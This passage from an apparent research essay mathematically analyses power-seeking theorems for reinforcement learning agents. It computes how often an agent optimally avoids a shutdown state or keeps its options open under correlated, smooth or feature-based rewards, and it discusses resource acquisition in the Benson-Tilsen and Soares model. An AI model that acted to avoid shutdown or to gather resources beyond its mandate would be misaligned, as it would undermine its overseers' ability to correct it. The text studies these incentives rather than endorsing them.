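The first term has mean 0. In the second, B − C is normal with mean 0 and variance 2(1−ρ). A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has mean absolute value σ√(2/π). With σ = √(2(1−ρ)), half of this is √((1−ρ)/π). *Moments of Maximum* (Finch, 2019) gives the same formula.

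Since B and C each have mean 0, this whole amount comes from being able to choose between them. Someone who knows the distribution of rewards but not yet the actual goal should give up at most this much reward to have both outcomes available instead of one. The amount is also the junction's POWER at every discount rate, while A has POWER 0.

Perfect correlation makes the choice worthless only if the two rewards also vary equally widely. Nadarajah and Kotz (2008), in *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables*, give a formula that allows for different variances. For two rewards with mean 0 it reduces to

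√((σ_B² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Bσ_C)/(2π)).

Suppose C is always worth twice B. Their correlation is 1, but the choice between them is still worth 0.40 because the agent can take C when both are positive and B when both are negative. Going right is then best with probability 0.55.

A is also worth more as an alternative when B and C are more similar. By Finch's formula for three variables, adding an independent A to a choice between B and C raises the expected best reward by (2 − √(1−ρ))/(2√π). This increase is 0.28 when B and C are independent, 0.36 when their correlation is 0.5 and 0.56 when they are identical. An agent that can still go either way therefore loses more if the left branch is closed, because the choice on the right is worth less.

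### A component that all three rewards share

Suppose each reward is the sum of a common term Z and a term of its own. Z adds the same amount to every reward, so it never affects which is largest. Three outcomes can have equal positive correlation c in this way if each reward is √c·Z plus √(1−c) times an independent normal variable. Going right therefore stays best with probability 2/3 for every c below 1, as with other exchangeable rewards.

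The shared component reduces the value of choosing between B and C to √((1−c)/π). At c = 0.75 this value is 0.28, half of what it is with independent rewards, although the agent goes right just as often.

The effect of the correlation between B and C depends on how it compares with their correlation with A. If A has correlation c with each of them, and B and C have a higher correlation ρ with each other, removing the component shared by all three leaves B and C with correlation (ρ−c)/(1−c). With ρ = 0.9 and c = 0.8, this is 0.5, so going right is best with probability 0.615. With the same ρ and c = 0, the probability would be 0.551.

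A component shared by only B and C does not cancel. For example, a robot's goal might attach some value, positive or negative, to being switched on. If A is shutdown, B and C both include that value and A doesn't. When that value dominates everything else, the agent is effectively comparing being on with being off, and each is equally likely to be better under this distribution.

### When A resembles an outcome on the right

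Now let A and B have correlation ρ, and let C be independent of both. The covariance of A − B and A − C is 1 − ρ, and their variances are 2(1−ρ) and 2, so their correlation is √(1−ρ)/2. A is then best with probability

1/4 + arcsin(√(1−ρ)/2)/(2π).

This falls from 1/3 at ρ = 0 towards 1/4 as ρ approaches 1, so the tendency to go right strengthens from 2/3 towards 3/4. Goals that make A attractive now usually make B attractive too, and B is slightly better half the time. The unrelated outcome, C, gains from this. At ρ = 0.9, A and B are each best with probability 0.275 and C with probability 0.449. (At exactly ρ = 1, A and B always tie, and going right is optimal for every goal.)

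For any set of correlations, Finch gives the correlation between A − B and A − C as

r = (1 − ρ_AB − ρ_AC + ρ_BC) / (2√((1−ρ_AB)(1−ρ_AC))).

The next table applies this to a correlation of 0.5 placed between different pairs, with all other pairs uncorrelated.

| Pairs with correlation 0.5 | Right is best | Expected better of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.56 |
| B and C | 0.615 | 0.40 |
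| A and B | 0.692 | 0.56 |
| A and B, B and C | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| A and B, A and C | 0.750 | 0.56 |
| All three | 0.667 | 0.40 |

The junction's POWER (last column) depends only on the correlation between B and C, while the probability of going right depends on all three correlations.

When the outcomes are correlated, the probability that the agent chooses A can be below 1/4. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow proves that an agent choosing among n acts picks any given one with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 1/4 for three acts. The proof assumes that the agent's desires about different possible worlds are independent, with symmetric distributions and a common mean. In the normal case, if A, B and C are independent, the differences A − B and A − C share only A. Their correlation therefore can't be negative, so the wedge is at least a quarter-turn and A's probability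 is at least 1/4.

Correlation can make A less likely to be best if A resembles both B and C. Suppose B and C are independent and A's reward is their sum divided by √2, which keeps its variance at 1. For most goals, either B or C is then better than A, and A is best with probability only 1/8. If B and C have correlation 0.5 and A is again their sum rescaled to variance 1, the probability is 1/12. It approaches zero as the correlation between B and C approaches 1.

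### Why A cannot be best more than half the time

There is no corresponding way to push A's probability above 1/2. A can be the best outcome only if its reward is higher than B's, so the probability that A is best can't exceed the probability that A is better than B. If A and B are equally likely to have the higher reward, A is best at most half the time.

This proof works for any number of outcomes on the right, with any dependence among them, as long as one of them is at least as likely to be better than A as to be worse. If the rewards are jointly normal with a common mean, every outcome on the right meets this condition, even if the variances are unequal, because the difference between its reward and A's is normal with mean 0.

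The result also holds at any discount rate. The value of a path is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights add up to the same total for every path from the start, so the difference in value between two paths is also normal with mean 0. If going left commits the agent to a single path, going right is optimal for at least half of goals, including when the junction's own reward counts.

Gallow uses a similar comparison in a game where an agent can take today's prize or wait for later ones. Each later prize is as likely to be better than today's as to be worse, but today's prize is better than all of them far less than half the time. If the later prizes are correlated, that chance can be higher, but it is still at most half. It reaches half when the later prizes are all worth the same, and the agent is then equally likely to take today's prize or wait.

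When rewards are jointly normal with equal means, correlation can remove the tendency to avoid a single shutdown state, but it cannot create a tendency to choose that state. The reversal in the two-room example required a choice on both sides.

The bound no longer applies if A has a higher mean than the other outcomes, as it might after training. With a mean half a standard deviation higher, A is better than B 64% of the time. If B and C are nearly identical, A is the best of the three almost as often.

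Equal means aren't sufficient without normality, because the difference between two rewards can be skewed. Suppose A is always worth 1, while B and C are both worth 10 with probability 1/10 and both worth 0 otherwise. All three have mean 1, but A is best 90% of the time. The junction's POWER still equals A's, since the rare large reward makes up for the frequent small losses. More generally, equal means guarantee that a choice between outcomes has at least as much POWER as a single outcome, but not that it is optimal more often. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* loosely links optimality probability to median value and POWER to mean value.

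Differences between outcomes can also be skewed when the outcomes have identical distributions. Suppose A and B are worth 1 and 0, 2 and 1, or 0 and 2, each with probability 1/3, and C always equals B. Every outcome is worth 0, 1 or 2 equally often, yet A is best two times in three, by a margin of 1, and worse than B and C by 2 the rest of the time. The dependence alone reverses the tendency here, so the safe conclusion about correlation relies on an assumption, such as joint normality, that makes A equally likely to be better or worse than each other outcome.

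### Adding more outcomes

Showing how the number of options interacts with their similarity requires more than two outcomes on the right. Let the right branch have n outcomes, each pair with correlation ρ, and let A be independent of them. A is best when the differences between A and each of the n outcomes are all positive, and each pair of differences has correlation (1+ρ)/2. For n normal variables with equal correlation r above 1/2, *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) proves that the probability that all are positive falls like n^(1−1/r), apart from a factor that changes no faster than the square root of log n. With r = (1+ρ)/2, the exponent is −(1−ρ)/(1+ρ).

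The exponent is −1/3 for ρ = 0.5 and about −1/19 for ρ = 0.9, compared with −1 for independent rewards. With a thousand outcomes on the right, A's probability of being best, calculated numerically, is about 3% at ρ = 0.5 and about 23% at ρ = 0.9, compared with 0.1% for independent rewards. High correlation therefore removes most of the effect of having many options, although A's probability still falls to zero as n grows for any fixed ρ below 1. In a real environment, ρ may not stay fixed, because new outcomes may lie between old ones and resemble them more closely.

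Correlation also reduces the effect of splitting B into lights-on and lights-off versions, which raised the probability of going right to 3/4 when rewards were independent. If the two versions instead have correlation 0.99, the three-variable formula in Xu and colleagues gives A a probability of

1/8 + (arcsin 0.995 + 2 arcsin 0.5)/(4π) = 0.325,

so the probability of going right is 0.675, close to the original 0.667. Splitting shutdown in the same way lowers it to 0.651, whereas with independent rewards it fell to 0.5.

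## Rewards that vary smoothly over space

When outcomes are places, the correlation between their rewards usually depends on how far apart they are, so adding places to a map also changes how similar the options' rewards are. Suppose the rewards of a grid's cells come from a Gaussian process with mean 0, variance 1 and length-scale ℓ, so that the rewards of two cells at distance d have correlation exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

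Along a line, the reward rises through its mean once every 2πℓ on average, or about once every six length-scales (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*). If the length-scale ℓ is ten cells, a corridor of 1,000 cells has about 16 stretches of above-average reward, and the reward climbs more than two standard deviations above the mean in about two places.

Unlike results for IID rewards, these counts don't depend on how finely the modeller divides the corridor, because cutting every cell in half doubles both the number of cells and ℓ measured in cells.

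### POWER as an expected maximum

For each visit distribution f available from a state s, let

g = ((1−γ)/γ)(f − e_s),

where e_s is 1 at s and 0 elsewhere, and so removes the initial visit. The entries of g are never negative and add up to 1. They give the share of the discounted future that the policy spends in each state, and

POWER(s, γ) = E[max over available g of Σ g(s′) R(s′)].

If R is a Gaussian process, each of these sums is a normal variable, and together they form another Gaussian process, indexed by policies instead of places. The discounted returns of two policies from s differ by a normal variable with mean 0 and variance

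(f − f′)ᵀK(f − f′),

where K is the matrix of covariances between states' rewards. POWER rescales this variance by ((1−γ)/γ)². For a patient agent that settles permanently in one of two cells, the rescaled variance is simply 2(1 − exp(−d²/2ℓ²)).

The published definition of POWER requires bounded rewards, but POWER is also finite for normally distributed rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that POWER never exceeds the expected reward of the best state in the environment, because a weighted average of rewards can't exceed the largest reward. The same argument holds for normal rewards, and with N states and the kernel above, the expected reward of the best state is at most √(2 log N), which is 4.3 for a grid of 10,000 cells.

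Nobody appears to have published a calculation of POWER under Gaussian-process rewards. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) comes closest, studying agents that act on a compressed summary of the reward function. Suppose such an agent is patient, can reach and stay in any state, and keeps only one number about its reward function. Under any Gaussian prior, its best plan is to compare the rewards of two states and go to the better one. If the prior is smooth, Ollivier suggests, the two states should be far apart, since a second measurement close to the first adds little information. POWER applies to the same kind of agent, but with no limit on what it knows about its reward function. The results below apply standard theorems about normal variables to that case.

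### Comparing sets of options

The main tool is the Sudakov–Fernique inequality. Let X₁, …, Xₙ and Y₁, …, Yₙ be two sets of jointly normal variables, with each Xᵢ having the same mean as Yᵢ. If

E(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² ≤ E(Yᵢ − Yⱼ)² for every pair i and j,

then E max Xᵢ ≤ E max Yᵢ. In other words, shrinking the differences between options lowers the expected value of the best one, or at least doesn't raise it.

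Chatterjee (2008), in *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality*, proves this in about two pages. The proof replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, (1/β) log Σ exp(βxᵢ), and gradually turns the X variables into the Y variables. The approximation's expected value then changes at a rate proportional to the average of

Σ pᵢpⱼ [E(Yᵢ − Yⱼ)² − E(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)²],

where pᵢ is option i's share of the sum of exponentials. (This is for means of zero; other means drop out.) No term is negative, so the expected value can only rise. Letting β grow without limit recovers the true maximum. The individual variances don't appear in the condition, since a component shared by every option changes the variances without making the choice more valuable.

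When an agent can settle in any one of a set of cells, raising ℓ makes rewards smoother and shrinks the difference in reward between every pair of cells. The agent's POWER therefore never rises as ℓ increases, whatever the shape of the set.

The inequality also shows how far apart cells must be to count as separate options. If n cells are all at least two length-scales apart, the variance of the difference between any two cells' rewards is at least 86% of what it would be if the rewards were independent. POWER is then at least 93% of its independent value, because it scales with the square root of that variance. At a separation of one length-scale, the lower bound on POWER drops to 63% of its independent value. *Moment Inequalities for Suprema of Gaussian Random Processes* (Diaconu, 2025) mentions a general lower bound of this type, Sudakov's minoration inequality. If a set contains n options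 whose differences all have standard deviation at least ε, the expected maximum is at least a fixed constant times ε√(log n).

Chatterjee's error bound covers options that are close together. If no squared difference changes by more than δ on average, the expected maximum changes by at most √(δ log n). Comparing a clump of n cells, all within distance w of each other, with n copies of a single cell gives

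POWER of the clump ≤ (w/ℓ)√(log n).

For a clump one-tenth of a length-scale wide, the bound is 0.15 with ten cells and 0.26 with a thousand, whereas independent rewards would give 1.54 and 3.24. If the cells lie in a row, the true figure is lower still, at about 0.04 regardless of the number of cells.

The rule that smoothness lowers POWER can fail for policies that keep moving. Suppose an agent chooses between two distant patrol routes, each made of ten adjacent cells, and divides its time equally among the cells of the chosen route. With independent rewards, good and bad cells largely cancel, each route's average has variance 1/10, and the choice is worth 0.18. If ℓ is much longer than a route but much shorter than the distance between them, all ten cells of a route have nearly the same reward, so they no longer cancel and the choice is worth 0.56.

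The Sudakov–Fernique inequality cannot show how smoothness affects which action is more likely to be optimal, but a companion result, Slepian's lemma, can in one case. *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) states that if two Gaussian processes have equal variances, the one with larger differences has a stochastically larger maximum, meaning that its maximum is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. Suppose the left branch is a single cell whose reward is independent of all the rewards on the right. Making the right-hand cells' rewards more alike can then lower, but not raise, the chance that one of them exceeds the left cell's reward. When both branches contain several cells, smoothness affects both, and the result depends on the layout.

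### Ten adjacent cells against four distant ones

A patient agent faces two one-way doors. The first leads to a row of ten adjacent cells and the second to four isolated cells. The agent can settle in any cell behind the door it takes. All fourteen cells lie on one line, with the row in the middle and two isolated cells on each side. Each isolated cell is 1,000 cell widths from its nearest neighbors.

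With IID rewards, the isolated cells include the best outcome with probability 4/14, or 29%. The table shows results for increasing length-scales, with POWER measured at the position just behind each door.

| Length-scale, in cells | Isolated cells best | POWER, row of ten | POWER, four isolated cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (independent) | 29% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
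| 100 | 79% | 0.04 | 1.0 |

When ℓ is much larger than the row and much smaller than the spacing, the ten cells of the row behave like one outcome. The agent then compares five nearly independent rewards, four of them behind the second door, so the isolated cells are best about 80% of the time. The second door's branch has higher POWER and is more likely to be optimal because its cells are spread out, even though it has fewer of them. The advantage shifts to this branch gradually, mostly as ℓ grows from one to ten cells and the row stops containing several distinct options.

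The orbit theorems still imply an advantage for the row, because it contains a copy of the four isolated cells. But as with the two rooms, a smooth kernel puts all the similar outcomes in the larger branch, and that arrangement is one of the few exceptions in the orbit.

Tarsney's theorem about inclusion still applies at any finite length-scale, so adding an eleventh cell to the row makes the row slightly more likely to contain the best outcome, however closely the new cell resembles its neighbours.

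### Very smooth rewards

Once ℓ is much larger than the whole map, even the isolated cells resemble each other. The reward at position x on a line is then close to

R(0) + bx,

where the slope b is normal with standard deviation 1/ℓ. The next term in the expansion, which measures curvature, has a coefficient that shrinks like 1/ℓ² and soon becomes negligible. R(0) is the same for every cell and doesn't affect any choice. What remains is a random linear function of position.

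Barthelmé and Usevich (2019), in *Spectral properties of kernel matrices in the flat limit*, prove a precise version of this by splitting the random rewards into uncorrelated patterns. For a fixed set of points on a line, the leading pattern is constant, the second is linear in position, and the third is quadratic. As the length scale ℓ grows, the variance of the linear pattern falls like 1/ℓ² and that of the quadratic pattern falls like 1/ℓ⁴.

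The rewards of different cells converge in this limit, so POWER tends to zero. But multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which action is best, so the optimality probabilities approach definite values. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about statistical prediction. If the variance grows with the length-scale, Gaussian processes with a very smooth kernel become polynomials, not just flat functions.

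A linear function on a line is highest at one of the two ends. When the row of ten is in the middle, both ends are isolated cells, so the second door is optimal with probability approaching 100%. Moving the row to one end of the line, with the same spacing, lowers this to 50%, because the row then contains one of the two ends. In the very smooth limit, the comparison between ten cells and four therefore depends only on which extreme positions each branch can reach.

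The same applies to a choice between one permanent outcome, such as shutdown, and free settlement elsewhere. If the shutdown cell lies between cells that the other branch can reach, some reachable cell is better for almost every reward function. If it lies beyond all of them, it is best half the time, which is the most that the earlier bound for normal rewards with equal means allows. (This assumes that shutdown matters to the goal only through its position. A separate value on being switched on would not follow the linear pattern.)

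In two dimensions, the slope is equally likely to point in any direction, and the best cell is a corner of the smallest convex region containing all reachable cells. For an agent that can settle anywhere in that region,

POWER ≈ (perimeter of the region) / (2√(2π) ℓ), or about 0.2 × perimeter/ℓ.

This follows from multiplying the expected steepness, √(π/2)/ℓ, by half the region's average width. Cauchy proved that the average width of a convex region is its perimeter divided by π. A square room 10 metres on each side therefore has the same POWER as a very narrow corridor 20 metres long, since both perimeters are 40 metres. Access to a single point outside the region can raise POWER a lot, even though adding more places to settle inside it has no effect.

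This conclusion depends on the kernel being smooth at short distances. Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein considers the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²) unrealistically smooth for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family, which has adjustable roughness. Matérn kernels that produce differentiable reward functions still have a linear limit. The exponential kernel, exp(−d/ℓ), belongs to the same family, but its functions are not differentiable at any point. Barthelmé and Usevich show that all its non-constant patterns shrink at the same rate, so the linear pattern does not come to dominate.

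Under this rougher kernel, very long length-scales turn the reward on a line into a random walk in continuous space. Its highest point lies within a tenth of the line's length from either end with probability 41%, and in the middle half with probability 1/3. The highest reward is therefore still more likely to be near the ends, but the advantage is much weaker than under the smoother kernel. Rewards at nearby points also differ more. For two points a hundredth of a length-scale apart, the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.01 under the smoother kernel.

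### Smooth rewards and smooth POWER

Proposition 5.5 of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* limits how much POWER can differ between two states that can each reach the other in one step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, the difference is at most (c − b)(1 − γ), which is 0.01 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. This result is about the smoothness of POWER and does not require rewards to vary smoothly across states.

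POWER varies smoothly between nearby states even if the rewards do not. An agent in one of two neighbouring states can step to the other and then act as if it had started there, so it loses only one step. The same reasoning gives a bound for unbounded rewards with mean 0, where each state has at least γ times the POWER of the other. For states k steps apart along a path that the agent can travel both ways, the factor is γᵏ. At γ = 0.999, the two ends of a 100-step corridor therefore have POWER within about 10% of each other, even if every cell's reward is independent.

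Even when rewards are smooth, nearby cells can differ greatly in POWER if the move between them is irreversible. If ℓ is several metres, a cell at the edge of a pit has almost the same reward as the cell at the bottom, half a metre away. But an agent at the edge can still go anywhere, while one at the bottom can never leave and has POWER 0.

### Distance in space and distance in steps

A kernel needs a distance between states, and the MDP doesn't specify one. Straight-line distance suits goals about physical quantities such as temperature or noise. Two cells on opposite sides of a thin wall then have similar rewards, even if walking between them takes an hour. A modeller could instead count the steps between states, so that states have similar rewards when the agent can move quickly between them.

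Substituting step counts for d in exp(−d²/2ℓ²) doesn't always work, because it can produce covariances that no set of random variables could have. In the fork, for example, the start, B and C are each one step from the junction and two steps from each other, and the formula fails for these four states when ℓ exceeds about 1.2 steps.

Ollivier avoids this problem with a different construction, which makes a reward function less probable the larger its average squared change across the transitions in a dataset. A small extra penalty on the size of the rewards keeps the distribution well defined. If this penalty is negligible, each transition is equally common in the data, and the transitions form a tree, then the variance of the difference between two states' rewards is proportional to the number of steps between the states, ignoring direction.

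In the plain fork, B and C are two steps apart and A is three steps from each. Using these variances in the earlier formula for three normal outcomes, a patient agent's probability of going right is 63%, a little below the 67% for independent rewards. The position of the junction matters more:

| Layout of the fork | Steps between B and C | Steps from A to B or C | Right is best |
|---|---|---|---|
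| Plain fork | 2 | 3 | 63% |
| Ten extra steps before the junction | 2 | 13 | 56% |
| Ten extra steps after the junction, on each path | 22 | 13 | 73% |

If the paths to B and C share a long approach before they split, the rewards at B and C are more similar to each other than to the reward at A, which weakens the case for keeping the choice open. If the paths split early and lead far apart, the rewards at B and C differ more from each other than either does from the reward at A, and the case is stronger than with independent rewards. Smoothness over straight-line distance can produce other patterns. If B is just across the wall from A, their rewards are correlated even though they are on different branches, and the probability of going right rises towards 75% when C is far away.

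So far, travel time has not reduced the value of the agent's rewards. In the example of the two doors, suppose the agent has to walk 1,000 steps to reach an isolated cell. With γ = 0.99, the reward there is discounted to about 0.00004 of its original value. It keeps half its value only if γ is at least about 0.9993. Widely separated options are often slow to reach, so an impatient agent may gain little from the spread that makes them valuable to a patient one.

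Discounting also limits how much of the reward function matters. Consider an agent that walks along an open line, one cell per step. If its horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, is much shorter than ℓ, the reward is close to linear over the region it cares about. The best policy is to keep walking uphill. The discounted average of its distance from the start is then 1/(1−γ) cells, and

POWER ≈ 0.8 / (ℓ(1−γ)).

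With ℓ = 100 cells and γ = 0.9, this is 0.08. Doubling the length-scale has the same effect as halving the horizon, so a reward that varies greatly across the map can still be almost constant within a short-sighted agent's horizon.

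## Rewards built from a few features

People who write reward functions usually pick a few measurable properties of a state, such as the number of coins the agent holds, and compute the reward from those. Two states then earn similar rewards because they have similar properties, rather than because they are close together, as with a kernel.

Turner and Tadepalli grant that this affects how to count goals. If every relabelling counts, any state can receive any number, and most of the resulting functions would look like random noise to a human. For example, shuffling the values of a football score among all possible positions of the players and the ball gives a function that no short rule about touchdowns could produce. The reward functions that someone might write are therefore not closed under relabelling, meaning that relabelling one usually gives a function outside the set.

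### Swapping features instead of states

Relabelling can still work if it applies to the features. Turner and Tadepalli show this for Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward that is a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent carries on the final screen. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If the weights make the key the best item, swapping its weight with any of the other three gives the agent a reason to leave. Leaving is therefore at least as likely as staying in at least three-quarters of each orbit.

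This guarantee is much weaker than the one for rewards that can differ on every screen, because screens that differ only in the score or the agent's position no longer count separately.

The proposition covers all weights, but the last step of its proof deals only with positive ones. If all four weights are negative, the best inventory is an empty one, which the agent can have in any room. The agent in the proof still usually leaves, because it picks at random among the best final screens, and most screens with an empty inventory can be reached only by leaving. An agent that broke ties by doing as little as possible would stay. If all four weights are positive, three-quarters is an underestimate for an agent that maximises reward, because it can finish with a sword and a key by exploring three more rooms, which always gives more reward than a key alone.

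All-zero weights are an exception for trained agents. They give the training procedure no signal, so its agents tend to stay in the first room, and swapping the weights changes nothing.

The swaps must also produce weights that designers might choose. If designers would only ever reward keys and swords, one swap remains and the guaranteed share drops to half. If they would only ever reward keys, no swap remains and the theorem gives no bound.

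Rewards built from features can strengthen or weaken the tendency to keep options open. Suppose a small room has outcomes A1 and A2, a large room has outcomes B1, B2 and B3, and the reward depends only on an outcome's colour, with an independent draw for each colour. If A1 and A2 are red, B1 and B2 are green, and B3 is blue, the large room contains two of the three colours and is best with probability 2/3, up from 3/5 when each outcome has an independent reward. If A1 is red, A2 is green and all three outcomes in the large room are blue, the large room is best with probability 1/3. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is on or off, each is best with probability 1/2, even if a running agent could reach a thousand different outcomes.

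An exchange of states carries over to features exactly when exchanging the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping their labels. In the first colouring, exchanging A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 carries over because it amounts to swapping red and green. The same exchange doesn't carry over in the second colouring, because red and green would both have to become blue.

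The test can also fail in environments that look symmetric. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of how far east and how far north the agent ends up. Going left leads to (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) or (1, 1). Swapping the two weights never turns the left-hand outcomes into the right-hand ones. If both weights are negative, for example, going left is best both before and after the swap. But reversing the signs of both weights does turn one side into the other. If a designer is as likely to choose any pair of weights as its negative, each direction is best half the time.

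### Linear rewards and extreme points

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the whole problem can be restated in terms of features. Let Φ be a table with one row for each state and one column for each feature, and let w be the list of weights. The rewards are then

R = Φw.

If the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance matrix of the rewards is ΦΦᵀ, so the covariance between two states' rewards is the dot product of their feature vectors. Two states with no non-zero feature in common have uncorrelated rewards, and two states with the same feature values always have the same reward.

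The value of a policy with visit distribution f is

fᵀΦw = (Φᵀf)ᵀw,

so a policy matters only through Φᵀf, its discounted total of each feature. A world with a million states and two features reduces to a set of points in a plane. States with equal features count once, which removes the problem of splitting an outcome into lights-on and lights-off versions, provided the lights aren't a feature.

With a linear reward, only extreme points (those that are not weighted averages of other available points) can be uniquely best. The rest are dominated, like the policy of alternating between two states. A state that could be uniquely best if each state could have any reward may therefore never be uniquely best once the reward depends on features.

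With one feature, at most two values can be uniquely best, the highest and the lowest. With k features that are each either present or absent, there are at most 2^k distinct points, and each of them can be uniquely best. With two features that vary continuously, there is no limit to how many points can be uniquely best, since any number of points can lie on a circle.

With two features, the extreme points are the corners of the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points. If the feature weights are independent and normal with equal variance, the probability that a given corner is best is the angle through which the polygon's edge turns there, divided by 360 degrees. A sharp corner is therefore best more often than a blunt one, and each corner of a square is best with probability 1/4.

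Depending on how the features are arranged, shutdown can be much less likely or much more likely to be optimal than it would be if rewards were independent. Suppose shutdown contains none of the features, and the other branch offers k outcomes that each contain one unit of a different feature. Shutdown is then best only when all k weights are negative. If the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this has probability 1/2^k, which is the lower limit in Gallow's theorem. With ten outcomes, the probability is about 0.1%, compared with 9% if all eleven rewards were drawn independently from one distribution. If the ten outcomes instead contain different amounts of a single feature, shutdown is best whenever that feature's weight is negative, which happens 50% of the time.

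### Nine outcomes described by two numbers

An action can lead to more states and still be best less often. Suppose the reward depends on how many coins and keys an agent has at the end, and that the agent is patient. Going left leads to a free choice among three outcomes, and going right to a free choice among six:

- Left: (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), where the first number counts coins and the second counts keys.
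- Right: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (4, 4).

The extreme points of the whole set are the four corners of a square. Three of them are on the left and only (4, 4) is on the right. The other five outcomes on the right lie inside the square, so they can never be uniquely best. The probability of going right depends on how the weights are distributed.

| Assumption about rewards | Right is best |
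|---|---|
| A separate independent reward for each outcome | 67% |
| Independent weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative | 25% |
| Normal weights with mean 0 and correlation 0.5 | 33% |
| Both weights positive | 100% |
| Both weights negative | 0% |

The second row follows because (4, 4) is best only when both weights are positive. The third row uses the formula for two correlated normal variables that appears in the calculations for the fork.

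The left branch also has more POWER when the weights are independent normal variables with variance 1. The perimeter rule, which was an approximation for very smooth rewards, is exact here because the rewards are linear. By this rule, the left branch has a POWER of 2.7 and the right branch 2.1, because the three outcomes on the left are more spread out.

The last two rows of the table show that the incentive to seek power depends heavily on whether the designer wants more of a feature or less. In a game where reward is a weighted sum of resources, a player with only negative weights does best by throwing its resources away and gathering no more. Even this player might need power in some versions of the game. If it started with a huge stock, it might have to build machinery to dispose of it, and it would benefit from defeating an opponent who could force resources on it. Whether it needs power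 depends on how easily it can reach outcomes with little of each resource.

The designer's choice of features can matter as much as the signs of the weights. For example, if the reward depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations, the tendency to keep options open can disappear entirely.

### Goals that the choice cannot affect

An agent whose reward depends on only one or two features can be indifferent between two actions. If neither action changes what the agent can do about those features, both are optimal. For example, an agent that cares only about the weather on a distant planet has no reason either to keep its options open or to give them up.

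Goals that leave the agent indifferent to a choice are more common when the choice affects fewer features and when the goal depends on fewer features. Suppose the choice affects five of 100 features, and each goal depends on a given number of randomly picked features. The agent is indifferent under 90% of goals that depend on two features, but under only 32% of goals that depend on twenty.

Shutdown usually affects more than five features, because it affects every feature the agent could later have influenced, directly or indirectly, if it had stayed on. If that is 60 features out of 100, only 16% of goals that depend on two features leave the agent indifferent to shutdown. An agent with a narrow goal will therefore probably be indifferent to small choices, but is much less likely to be indifferent to choices that determine whether it can act at all.

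### A few states that matter

A reward can also be sparse because few states have nonzero reward. Suppose each state independently has reward 1 with probability p and reward 0 otherwise. These rewards are IID, so the IID-reward theorems that allow ties apply, and the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal. Ties are now common, though, because each reward can take only two values.

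In the fork, shutdown (A) is strictly best if A is rewarded and B and C are not, which has probability p(1−p)². Keeping options open is strictly best if A is not rewarded and at least one of B and C is, which has probability (1−p)(1−(1−p)²). A small p describes a goal of reaching a few states, and a large p describes a goal of avoiding a few states.

| Chance that a state is rewarded | Shutdown strictly best | Options strictly best | Tie | Odds for options | Extra POWER of junction |
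|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1% | 17.1% | 74.8% | 2.1 to 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 3 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9.9% | 89.2% | 11 to 1 | 0.09 |

The odds of strictly preferring to stay on, against strictly preferring shutdown, are (2−p)/(1−p), where p is the probability that a state is rewarded. They approach 2 to 1 as rewarded states become rare and grow without limit as unrewarded states become rare. An agent with only a few states to avoid strictly prefers shutdown only if B and C are both bad, which seldom happens.

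However, the odds can mislead because they leave out ties. The probability that options are strictly best exceeds the probability that shutdown is strictly best by p(1−p), which is 9 percentage points at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. The junction's advantage in POWER is also p(1−p). An agent that broke ties at random would keep its options open 54.5% of the time in both cases.

A small penalty on either side would break the ties. If going right took slightly more effort, the agent would choose shutdown 83% of the time at p = 0.1 and 90% of the time at p = 0.9. A slight advantage to going right would have the opposite effect. When rewards are sparse and there are very few options, the agent's choice therefore depends mostly on details outside the goal.

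Ties become less common as the number of options grows. With ten outcomes on the right and p = 0.1, options are strictly best 59% of the time, shutdown is strictly best 3%, and the rest are ties. With 1,000 outcomes and p = 0.001, options are strictly best 63% of the time and shutdown only 0.04%. How often options are strictly best depends on the expected number of rewarded outcomes within reach, which can be large even if each outcome is very unlikely to be rewarded.

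These figures assume that each state is rewarded independently of the others. If B and C are always rewarded together, shutdown and keeping options open are equally likely to be strictly best, each with probability p(1−p). This happens when a sparse reward depends on a feature shared by all the outcomes on the right.

### Taking resources from places that don't matter

An agent may have no preference about what happens in a place but still have a use for its contents. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this case without random goals or relabelling.

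The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each with a finite set of possible states. At every time step, the agent chooses an action in each region. How a region changes depends only on its own state and the action taken there. The agent also has a pool of resources to allocate among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource if it makes further actions possible.

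The agent's utility is a sum of terms, one for each region's final state. The agent knows how everything works and chooses the best feasible strategy. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is constant, so if its goal depends on only a few regions, it is indifferent to all the others. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) restates the model with utility summed over every time step.

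The theorems use two definitions. A null action in a region yields no resources beyond those the agent put in. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that returns everything invested in it and at some point yields something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example because it requires every step to return what the agent invested in that step.

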